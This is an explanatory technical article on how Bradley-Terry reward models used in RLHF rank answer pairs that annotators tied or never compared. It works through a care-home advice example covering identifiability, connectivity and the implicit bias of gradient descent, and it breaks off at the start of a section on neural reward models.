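# How reward models rank answers that people tied or never compared

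## How human comparisons become a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers of AI chatbots train it on human judgements about pairs of answers. They then use its scores to train the chatbot's language model, the system that generates its text, to favour answers that people would rate highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when nobody could write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

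Annotators judge only a small number of pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and any two scores nearly always differ, so the model ranks nearly every pair, including answers that annotators called equal or never compared.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers take a language model that has learned to continue web text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. Next they collect human comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

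### Making the dataset

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. Answer F is frank and recommends one option, but it contains a factual error. F+ is the same answer with the error corrected. W is warm and says more about her distress and less about what she should do, but it also contains a factual error. W+ is W with the error corrected. Annotators compare F with F+ and W with W+, and choose the corrected answer each time. Nobody compares a frank answer with a warm one.

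Each comparison becomes one row of the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other one. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the difference between them.

Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle; some early projects used eight points, which leaves no middle and forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the annotator preferred. Annotators can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Human judgements are expensive (Lambert puts one comparison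 at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt), so even a large dataset covers a tiny share of the answers a language model could produce.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Sports statisticians use it to rate players from match results. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. The model assumes that

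P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of all four answers about the care home would change no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

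Training looks for scores under which the recorded choices would have been likely. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected one's. Each training step moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Differentiating the loss shows that this raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, both in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model currently gives to the rejected answer being preferred.

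| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Size of the push on each score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the model scores F+ at 0.2 and F at 0.7, it has the pair in the wrong order. The gap is −0.5, the model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.38, and the push is 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, F+ rises to 0.51 and F falls to 0.39, which puts the pair in the right order after one step. The next push will be weaker, but it will never reach zero, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though more and more slowly.

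That calculation treats the two scores as numbers that can vary independently, as they could in a table of tennis players. In a reward model, a neural network produces both scores. Developers start from a pretrained language model, called the base model (Lambert notes that it has usually already been trained to answer questions), and add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Each training step changes the network's weights, and the same weights produce the scores of W, W+ and every other answer. Fang and colleagues contrast a separate strength for each competitor with a single function of prompt and answer that all comparisons share. The shared function makes a reward model useful because it can score text that did not exist when the annotators worked.

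Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe two approximations in standard RLHF. Developers convert judgements about pairs into scores for single answers, and they rely on a model trained on finite data to score new answers correctly. The rankings of unjudged pairs depend on both approximations, so either can introduce errors.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers train the language model further on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so if W+ and F+ are the two candidates, they always choose W+ even if it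 leads by only a thousandth of a point.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this process drifts towards whatever text happens to get a high score, including text that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Calling the language model under training the policy, π, and the starting model π₀, they maximise

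average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have come apart: it is the average, over answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The number β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution. For any prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

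where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging turns it into the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Real training proceeds by many small updates and only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows where the updates lead.

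The formula also shows how strongly a score gap affects the policy. Suppose the starting model writes F+ and W+ equally often, and W+ scores half a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes W+ about 1.6 times as often as F+. With β = 0.1, it writes W+ e^5, or about 148, times as often. As Raheja and Pochhi note, without any penalty the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. The gap between F+ and W+ enters the formula in the same way as the gap between F+ and F, even though no annotator compared F+ with W+.

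Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It solves the policy formula for the score, which gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so developers can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model's probabilities. These probabilities also imply a score for every answer.

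### Kinds of ranking

A ranking is complete if, for every pair of items, it either places one above the other or counts them as equal. Exam marks rank a class completely, since students with the same mark are tied. A ranking is strict if it has no ties, like the finishing order of a race without dead heats. A partial ordering leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if someone looking for a flat ranks one above another only when it is both cheaper and larger, a cheap small flat and an expensive large one are left unranked.

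Verdicts are transitive when they chain together, as height comparisons do. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. A completion of a partial ordering ranks the remaining pairs without overturning any verdict. For example, socks go on before shoes and a shirt goes on before a jacket, but neither rule settles whether socks go on before the shirt. Any order for the four items that follows both rules is a completion, and there are several.

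The annotators' verdicts on the care-home answers also form a partial ordering. F+ is above F, W+ is above W, and the four pairs that match a frank answer with a warm one are unranked. A reward model gives each answer a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so its ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking is also strict for practical purposes, because two outputs of a neural network are seldom exactly equal. If the model ranks both judged pairs as the annotators did, its ranking is a completion of their partial ordering, but the two labels do not determine which one.

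The same rigidity prevents a reward model from representing cycles. If annotators mostly chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores could reproduce their choices. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by counting free quantities. Among n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own winning probability, but the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 independent score gaps to set them with. For the four answers here, three numbers fix six probabilities. The restriction is also useful, because it lets the model predict the results of comparisons nobody made. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether one scale underlies all the choices.

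### Reward models among other training signals

In 2022, a reward model trained on comparisons was the main signal for shaping a chatbot after its initial training. By 2026 it is one of several. Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a text predictor into a product. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests and the result serves as the reward. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 at large scale on checkable problems, then finished with a stage that combined these with reward models for general preferences. Learned preferences still matter most for questions that no program can check, such as the advice about the care home.

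Developers can use a language model as a judge in two ways. They can give it written instructions and have it compare answers in place of human annotators, which Lambert estimates costs less than a cent per comparison, and then train an ordinary reward model on the results. Or they can have it grade answers directly, in place of the reward model. Lambert reports that AI judges used this second way tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks for grading answers. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The mix of human and AI comparisons behind the leading models is not public.

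Written rubrics are the newest of these signals. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually drafted by a language model, and a judge checks the answer against it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) observes that rubric methods often still depend on reference answers or on preference labels for training the rubric writer. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge together on ordinary pairs of answers, and rewards them when their verdict matches the recorded preference.

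Many rubric systems also produce a single number. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Suppose the rubric for the care-home question gives weight 2 to factual accuracy, 1 to a clear recommendation and 1 to acknowledging the daughter's distress. If F+ meets the first two criteria and W+ meets the first and the last, they tie at 0.75. If the weight on distress is raised to 2, W+ leads by 0.8 to 0.6. Here too, a score ranks the frank answer against the warm one without anyone having compared them, though the weights that decide the ranking are at least visible.

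## How much of the ranking the comparisons settle

### Counting the rankings left open

Four answers can stand in 24 strict orders. The verdict that F+ beats F removes half of them, and the verdict that W+ beats W removes half of the rest. Six remain, listed here from best to worst:

- F+, F, W+, W
- F+, W+, F, W
- F+, W+, W, F
- W+, F+, F, W
- W+, F+, W, F
- W+, W, F+, F

F+ ranks above W+ in three of the six orders and below it in the other three. F+ ranks above W in five of the six, but nothing makes the orders equally likely, so the count doesn't justify a probability of five in six. The last order, in which both warm answers beat both frank ones, is how someone who cares about tone first and accuracy second would rank them, and there may be many such people.

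The same count works for any number of separate pairs. With k pairs, there are 2k answers and (2k)! possible orders. Each verdict halves the number of orders, because swapping the two answers in a pair reverses their order without changing the order within any other pair. So (2k)!/2^k orders are consistent with all the verdicts.

| Separate pairs | Answers | Pairs judged, out of all pairs | Orders that fit every verdict |
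| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 of 15 | 90 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 of 45 | 113,400 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 of 190 | about 2.4 × 10^15 |

Comparisons that share an answer settle more of the ranking. If an annotator also compared F+ with W+, three orders would remain whichever won. Comparing F with W+ instead would leave only the first order on the list if F won, but would rule out only that order if W+ won.

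### When the data determine Bradley-Terry scores

A reward model has to estimate the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order. In 1957 Lester Ford found the exact condition under which a set of comparisons has a single best-fitting set of Bradley-Terry scores (apart from a constant added to all of them). Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it using sport. The scores exist if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. Fang and colleagues state the same condition using the comparison graph, a network that links each pair of answers people compared. If each link is an arrow from winner to loser, Ford's condition holds when a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other.

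The care-home data fail it in two ways. First, F+ and W+ won all their comparisons, so a developer can put them in one group and F and W in the other. The loss keeps falling as F+'s score rises further above F's, so no finite gap minimises it. Second, a developer can separate the frank answers from the warm ones. No frank answer was compared with a warm one, so adding 10 to both warm scores, or subtracting 10 from both, leaves the loss unchanged.

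Runaway gaps do little harm to the ranking, since F+ still ends up above F. The missing link does more harm, because raising or lowering all the warm scores together changes which answer comes first. Butler and Whelan sort all pairs by tracing the arrows. If paths lead both ways between two answers, the fitted probability of a win lies strictly between 0 and 1. If paths lead only one way, it is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. If there is no path in either direction, they call the probability "arbitrary", meaning that every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. This is the case for all four pairs of a frank and a warm answer.

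A few more judgements would change this. Suppose ten annotators judge each of three pairs, and F+ beats F eight times, W+ beats W eight times and F+ beats W+ six times. The best-fitting gaps are then log(8/2) = 1.39 for the two corrections and log(6/4) = 0.41 between F+ and W+. The gap between F+ and W, which nobody has compared, must be log(8/2) + log(6/4) = 1.79, which gives F+ an 86% chance of beating W. These thirty judgements determine the probabilities for all six possible pairs, provided that a single scale underlies the choices.

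Fang and colleagues describe what statisticians can do without such links. They can add a penalty on large scores, or a prior belief about the scores, which guarantees a unique solution whatever the comparisons were. With a penalty on squared scores, the original two verdicts would give F+ and W+ the same score, and F+ would be as far above W as it is above F. That result comes from the penalty alone, and a different penalty could produce another.

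### Leaderboards and reward data

The Bradley-Terry model has a good record in rating chatbots against each other, but that record does not transfer directly to reward models, where each answer is compared far less often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the two uses. A public leaderboard had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In reward data, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons.

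Estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare this to sorting a list, which takes about that many steps. For the leaderboard's 130 models, N log N is roughly 630 (the bound leaves out a constant factor), and the leaderboard has thousands of times that many comparisons. For the dataset's 100,000 answers, N log N is over a million, but the dataset has only 50,000 comparisons. Even connecting all N answers into one network takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and the dataset has only N/2.

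Datasets settle more of the ranking when annotators rank several answers to each prompt. An annotator who ranks six answers for InstructGPT settles their order completely. Ford's condition still fails because the top answer never loses, but only the sizes of the gaps between the answers' scores are in doubt. The ranking covers only those six answers. If a chatbot later writes ten new answers to the same prompt, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and no annotator's verdict directly excludes any of those orders.

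Estimating a separate score for each answer is therefore infeasible, and nobody does it. Sun and colleagues explain that a reward model computes the score from features of the answer, much as an older method in sports analysis rates a new team from facts such as its line-up or funding. The reward model's features are an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. Because the score depends on these features, comparisons between other answers can affect F+ and W+. The size of the effect depends on which features differed between the answers compared.

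### Scores for different prompts

Even when annotators compare every pair of answers to every prompt, the data leave one added constant undetermined for each prompt, because the loss depends only on score gaps between answers to the same prompt. For example, every answer about the care home could gain 3 points while the answers to a request for a soup recipe kept their scores, and the loss would not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

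This is harmless in most uses. Best-of-n sampling picks among answers to a single prompt, and the constant shifts all their scores equally. In the formula for the best policy, the constant multiplies every term by the same factor, which the normalising constant Z(x) cancels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a related result for people who compare whole sequences of states. The choice probabilities for every pair of sequences determine the sequences' total rewards up to one added constant, and they determine the best policy completely. But the frank and warm answers respond to the same prompt, so a constant added to only one group can reverse their order.

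The constants begin to matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping the thousand highest-scoring answers in a whole dataset. That selection might favour the soup over the care home without any basis in the annotators' judgments. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which would determine the constants. They argue mainly that this would make labels more accurate, because people mislabel close pairs more often and, under certain assumptions about how quality is distributed, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average. In one worked case with answers to a single prompt, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and quadrupling the variance of the answers' quality raises this to 78%. But many people would have no opinion on whether a good soup recipe is better than good advice about a father,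 and a forced choice would record a preference anyway.

### What the loss recovers

So far the data have been a finite list of verdicts, and a larger dataset might seem to be the cure. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley-Terry loss would recover from unlimited data. They start from the share of comparisons that each answer wins:

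share(a over b) = (a beat b) / (a beat b + b beat a),

where the brackets hold how often each result occurs in the data. They then prove that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the pairs in the data, of the KL divergence between this share and the model's probability. Each pair's weight is the frequency with which people compared it.

Suppose annotators choose F+ over F 80% of the time. The KL term for that pair is zero if the model also gives F+ an 80% chance, and 0.19 if the model gives it 50%. For F+ and W+ the weight is zero, so the model can give any probability without changing the loss. The share of annotators who chose F+ over W+ is 0/0 because nobody compared the two. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training to the minimum recovers the right probabilities for almost every compared pair, if Bradley-Terry scores can represent the choices. The guarantee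 does not extend to other pairs. More comparisons of the same pairs would give more precise estimates of the score gaps the data already determine, but leave the other gaps undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

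Recovery can also fail on compared pairs when no single scale fits the choices. Pukdee and colleagues built artificial data with and without cycles of preference. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without cycles and 6.6 with them. They also caution that the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly when developers make the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, as with F and F+. The model suits data in which the winning and losing answers to a prompt arise independently, and an edited answer depends on the original.

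To measure how well a dataset covers the pairs on which a developer will use the model, they define its connectivity. For two score functions f and g, write D for the difference between the gaps that f and g assign to a pair. Then

connectivity = the smallest possible value of (average of D² over training pairs) / (average of D² over test pairs),

where f and g range over all the score functions the model could represent. If two functions can agree on every training pair and still disagree on test pairs, connectivity is zero. The care-home answers give an example. Let f score F+, F, W+ and W at 1, 0, 1 and 0, and let g score them at 1, 0, 3 and 2. Both put a gap of 1 on each judged pair, but f has F+ and W+ level while g puts W+ ahead by 2. The error bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove grows as connectivity shrinks, and at zero there is no bound. When every answer has its own score, their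 measure reduces to a standard measure of how well the links hold a network together.

Shared features can raise connectivity, but they need not. A model could describe each care-home answer by two numbers, one for being factually correct and one for being warm, each either 0 or 1, and score it as a × correct + b × warm. Both judged pairs differ in correctness and agree in warmth, so they push a upwards but don't constrain b. The order of F+ and W+ depends only on b, so connectivity is still zero. If annotators had compared a frank answer with a warm one on another question, such as whether to leave a job, the data would constrain b and the model would apply the result to the care home. The comparisons would then settle the order of F+ and W+, but that order may be a poor guide to the daughter's case, since a person can want bluntness about a job and gentleness about a parent.

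The way developers choose pairs therefore matters. In an experiment with sixteen artificial items and small neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the rejected item came from the bottom or the top of the scale. Connectivity fell more than a hundredfold at either extreme. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee an accurate model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the measure to a common way of making comparisons, in which a developer draws N answers and treats the best as the chosen one. If the rejected answer is an independent draw, the comparison graph approaches a star as N grows, with the best answer at the centre and few links among the others. If the rejected answer is the worst of its own batch, the graph shrinks towards a single link between the best answer and the worst. In both cases,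 the data contain less information about the middling answers as N grows.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets: UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions; HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which put more weight on safety; and SHP. They kept the embeddings from a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fixed and trained only a linear layer that turns an embedding into a score. They then tested all four reward models on pairs from UltraFeedback. The margin in the table is the average size of the learned score gaps.

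| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which Pukdee and colleagues credit to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback comes first, with large margins and fairly high connectivity. Four datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the two safety datasets slightly contradict it, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but does marginally better. The absolute values may be more informative. Connectivity would be 1 if training and test pairs had the same distribution. A value of 0.0009 means that, for at least one combination of features, the squared differences in the training pairs average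 about a thousandth of those in the test pairs, so the comparisons barely constrain how the model weighs that combination.

### The completion argument

These results support an argument about every reward model of the standard kind:

1. A reward model gives each answer a number, and two different numbers rank their answers.
2. The comparisons determine the order of some pairs and leave the order of others open.
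3. Where an order is open, score functions that fit the comparisons equally well rank the two answers in opposite ways.
4. So when a trained model ranks such a pair, something other than the comparisons has picked the order, and the model's full ranking is a completion of a partial one.

The opening premise is arithmetic, except in the rare case of exactly equal scores. A critic should focus on the claim that the comparisons leave some orders unsettled. That claim is plainly true if every answer has its own separate score. If answers share features, it depends on which functions the model can represent, and a simple enough class of functions might leave hardly any orders unsettled. Large networks can represent a much wider range of functions. Pukdee and colleagues point out that widening the class of functions can lower connectivity but never raise it, so a network whose weights can all change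 leaves at least as much unsettled as the linear layer in their table.

In the third step, a pair counts as "open" only if the data allow its gap to fall on either side of zero. If the data allow any gap between 1 and 3, the size is unsettled but the sign is known, so the pair doesn't count. Real reward models also get some of their training pairs wrong, so they fill in the ranking around the verdicts they reproduce and overturn a few others.

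The comparisons therefore cannot fully explain the ranking, and a developer who defends it by pointing to them leaves out part of the explanation. This does not imply that the order chosen for F+ and W+ is bad or random. The base model and the training procedure may strongly favour one order, and people may agree with it.

### Whether a narrow gap is a verdict

A defender of reward models might deny that a model really ranks F+ against W+ when their scores are close. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% chance of winning, which is close to even if read as a forecast of what annotators would choose.

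However, developers use the score to select answers and train models, not as a forecast. Best-of-n sampling takes the top answer however small its lead, and reinforcement learning with a small penalty β magnifies the lead. With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.2/0.05) = e^4, or about 55. If the starting model wrote F+ and W+ equally often, the best policy would write the higher-scoring one about 98% of the time. With β = 1 the factor would be only 1.22, so the reply is stronger when developers keep the penalty high and do not select the top answer. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since picking the best answer uses nothing else. They propose training with ordinary classifiers whose scores are not meant to be accurate probabilities of winning, so it would be odd to defend a doubtful order from such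 a model by saying that the probability is modest.

A small gap also isn't a reliable sign of caution. For a compared pair, 55% can reflect a nearly even split among the people who compared it. For F+ and W+, if nothing links them, the same comparisons would also have allowed 5% or 95%. Even with good links, the order of a pair is easiest to get wrong when the gap is small. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee for that order requires the error in the gap to be no larger than the true gap. An error of 0.3 can reverse a true lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 2.

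### Missing judgements and missing preferences

A more serious reply is that models are trained so that they can judge cases people haven't. A spam filter is useful because it can classify emails that no person has labelled, and a reward model is useful for the same reason. Sun and colleagues support this idea with a proof that, given enough comparisons and some assumptions about smoothness, the differences between a neural network's scores approach the true differences over a large part of the embedding space.

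Whether this answers the argument depends on why a pair has no verdict. Sometimes nobody has collected the judgement. Annotators may never have been asked to compare F+ with W, for example, but would have preferred the accurate answer for reasons they could give. The model's ranking is then a prediction, which a developer can check by collecting the comparison. In other cases, the person has no preference between the answers. The daughter reads F+ and W+ with care, sees what is good about each, and neither ranks one above the other nor regards them as equally good. (Philosophers dispute whether that description is coherent, and tie labels raise the same question.) Because she has no ranking, more annotation would not uncover one, and a score gap between the two answers predicts nothing about her preference.

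The convergence theorem covers only missing judgements. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer to a prompt has a true, fixed value, and that annotators differ because each adds a personal bias to it. Under that assumption, every missing verdict is a missing judgement, and the network has a target to approach. The theorem does not apply where no such value exists. It gives people who already accept the assumption a good reason to trust filling-in, but it does not support the assumption itself.

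Ordinary preference data does not record how many unjudged pairs are missing judgements and how many are missing preferences. I guess that missing judgements make up the large majority of all possible pairs, since most texts a language model could produce are obviously worse than a competent answer. That majority may matter less than it seems, because best-of-n sampling and the later stages of reinforcement learning choose among answers that are already good. Missing preferences are most likely among these answers, which no longer contain plain errors and often differ only in tone, length or emphasis.

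The distinction is also hard to apply. If a developer later requires annotators to choose between F+ and W+, they will choose, and the result will look like any other row in the data. Some of them may form a preference only while choosing. To find a missing preference, the developer needs an annotation form that lets people decline to rank, and some way to tell what they meant by declining.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

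Developers can also test a reward model by setting aside some of the comparisons, training on the rest, and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. A model that does so for 82% of pairs it has never seen has evidently learned something from the training comparisons that applies to new ones.

That is good evidence about missing judgements, because the model ranked most of the held-out pairs as people did without having seen their verdicts. But people had judged every one of those pairs, and a pair counts towards accuracy only if they picked a winner. Suppose annotators look at 1,000 pairs and pick a winner in 700. The developer drops the other 300, and the model gets 574 of the 700 right, which is 82%. The model also ranks the 300 dropped pairs, but another model could reverse every one of those rankings and have the same accuracy.

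Making annotators choose in the 300 pairs would not fix the test. If annotators with no preference picked at random, any model would match about half of their picks, and overall accuracy would drop to about 72%. A developer would take that figure as a sign of noisy labels or a weaker model, and could not tell from it that 300 of the pairs had no right answer.

The 82% in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues has another weakness as a defence. They relabelled the test pairs with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to judge all four datasets by the same standard, which is sensible for comparing datasets. But Skywork's scores also rank every pair, including any on which people would have declined to choose. On those pairs, a correct answer means only that the two reward models ranked the answers the same way.

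## How training decides the pairs nobody judged

Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons, and training produces one of them. A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever leads it to that function rather than others that fit the data equally well. For a reward model, this includes its features, its initial weights, the rule for updating them and when training stops.

### Two features and two comparisons

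Suppose a model scores answers on two facts: whether an answer is free from error (1 or 0), and how many sentences it has beyond the shortest answer. Written in that order, the care-home answers are

- F = (0, 0)
- F+ = (1, 0)
- W = (0, 1)
- W+ = (1, 2)

Correcting the frank answer didn't change its length, but correcting the warm one added a sentence. Each answer's score is a × correct + b × length. Both weights start at zero, so all four answers start with a score of zero.

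Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each comparison changes the weights by

step size × (1 − σ(gap)) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected one).

The features differ by (1, 0) in the frank pair and by (1, 1) in the warm pair. The factor 1 − σ(gap) is always positive, so both comparisons raise a, and the warm one also raises b. When both gaps are zero, the factor is 0.5 for each comparison, so one step of size 1 raises a from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.5. The scores are then 2 for W+, 1 for F+, 0.5 for W and 0 for F.

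More training increases the weights without changing this order. Since b stays positive, W+ stays above F+ and W above F. Since a stays larger than b, F+ stays above W. Although nobody compared a frank answer with a warm one or expressed a view about length, W+ comes first because whoever corrected the warm answer needed one more sentence to do it.

If the correction had shortened the warm answer instead, W would be (0, 2) and W+ would be (1, 1). The annotators would give the same two verdicts, but the warm difference would be (1, −1), and b would fall to −0.5 at the first step. F+ would then score 1, W+ 0.5, F 0 and W −1, so the frank answer would rank above the warm one in both versions.

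The starting weights can have the same effect. The next table uses the original lengths and changes only the starting value of b.

| Starting weight on length | Ranking after three steps | Step at which W+ leads F+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | W+, F+, W, F | 1 |
| −2 | F+, W+, F, W | 10 |
| −5 | F+, F, W+, W | about 300 |

After three steps, all three models rank both judged pairs as the annotators did, but their overall rankings all differ. If a developer starts b at −2, F+ ranks first after five steps and W+ ranks first after fifty.

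Training never changes some weights. If the second feature were warmth instead of length, neither comparison would change b, however long training ran. The sign of b's starting value would then determine whether F+ or W+ ranked first.

### The maximum-margin result

There is a general theorem about where such training leads. It applies when the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights puts every chosen answer above the rejected one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough step size, then converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution. Call the weights w. The maximum-margin solution ŵ is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every judged pair a gap of at least 1. After t steps,

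w(t) = ŵ × log t + a remainder,

and the remainder grows no faster than log log t. The weights grow forever, but their proportions settle down to those of ŵ. The reason is that the push from a comparison shrinks roughly as e^(−gap). Late in training, nearly all of the movement comes from the judged pairs with the smallest gaps, so the weights end up as a sum of those pairs' differences.

In the original example, the conditions are a ≥ 1 and a + b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet them are a = 1 and b = 0. The limiting direction therefore ignores length, and F+ and W+ tie along it. Training never reaches that direction, because b is positive at every step. Although b keeps growing, it grows much more slowly than a, and after a million steps it is still nearly a fifth of a. W+ scores higher than F+ because training approaches the limit so slowly.

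With other data, even the limit of training rewards length. Suppose the edit removed only half of the warm answer's error, so that W+ = (0.5, 2). The conditions become a ≥ 1 and 0.5a + b ≥ 1, and the maximum-margin solution is a = 1 and b = 0.5. Along that direction W+ scores 1.5 and F+ scores 1, so the longer answer with half an error ranks above the short one with no error, however long training runs.

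Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar effect in image classification. They trained a classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and added a number that imitated a background colour. The maximum-margin classifier relied partly on this colour, even though the shapes of the digits were enough to separate the classes perfectly. The more closely the colour matched the class in training, the worse the classifier did on test images where the match was reversed.

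### Why the starting point still matters

According to the theorem, the direction of the weights converges to the same limit from any starting point. It approaches that limit at a rate of only about 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. In practice, the starting point can therefore still affect the direction of the weights long after the loss has become tiny.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied a simple network with D layers whose weights all start at size α. Early in training, the network behaves like a linear score on features fixed at the start. This phase ends only when the loss falls to around e^(−α^D), up to a constant in the exponent. With two layers and α = 10, that is e^(−100), or about 10^(−43). Some of the limits theorists had described appeared only at losses well below 10^(−100), which no practical training run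 reaches.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which solution training reaches. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, on a small artificial dataset. Adam ranked every training example correctly but did not converge to the maximum-margin solution. Developers train most language models with Adam or a close variant, so the theorem doesn't describe their reward models exactly, even in the limit.

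### From two features to a neural network

A neural reward model has thousands of features, and no developer picks them by hand. They are the numbers in the base model's embedding, h, and they come from pretraining. The scoring layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Developers usually initially set these weights at random, as Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*.

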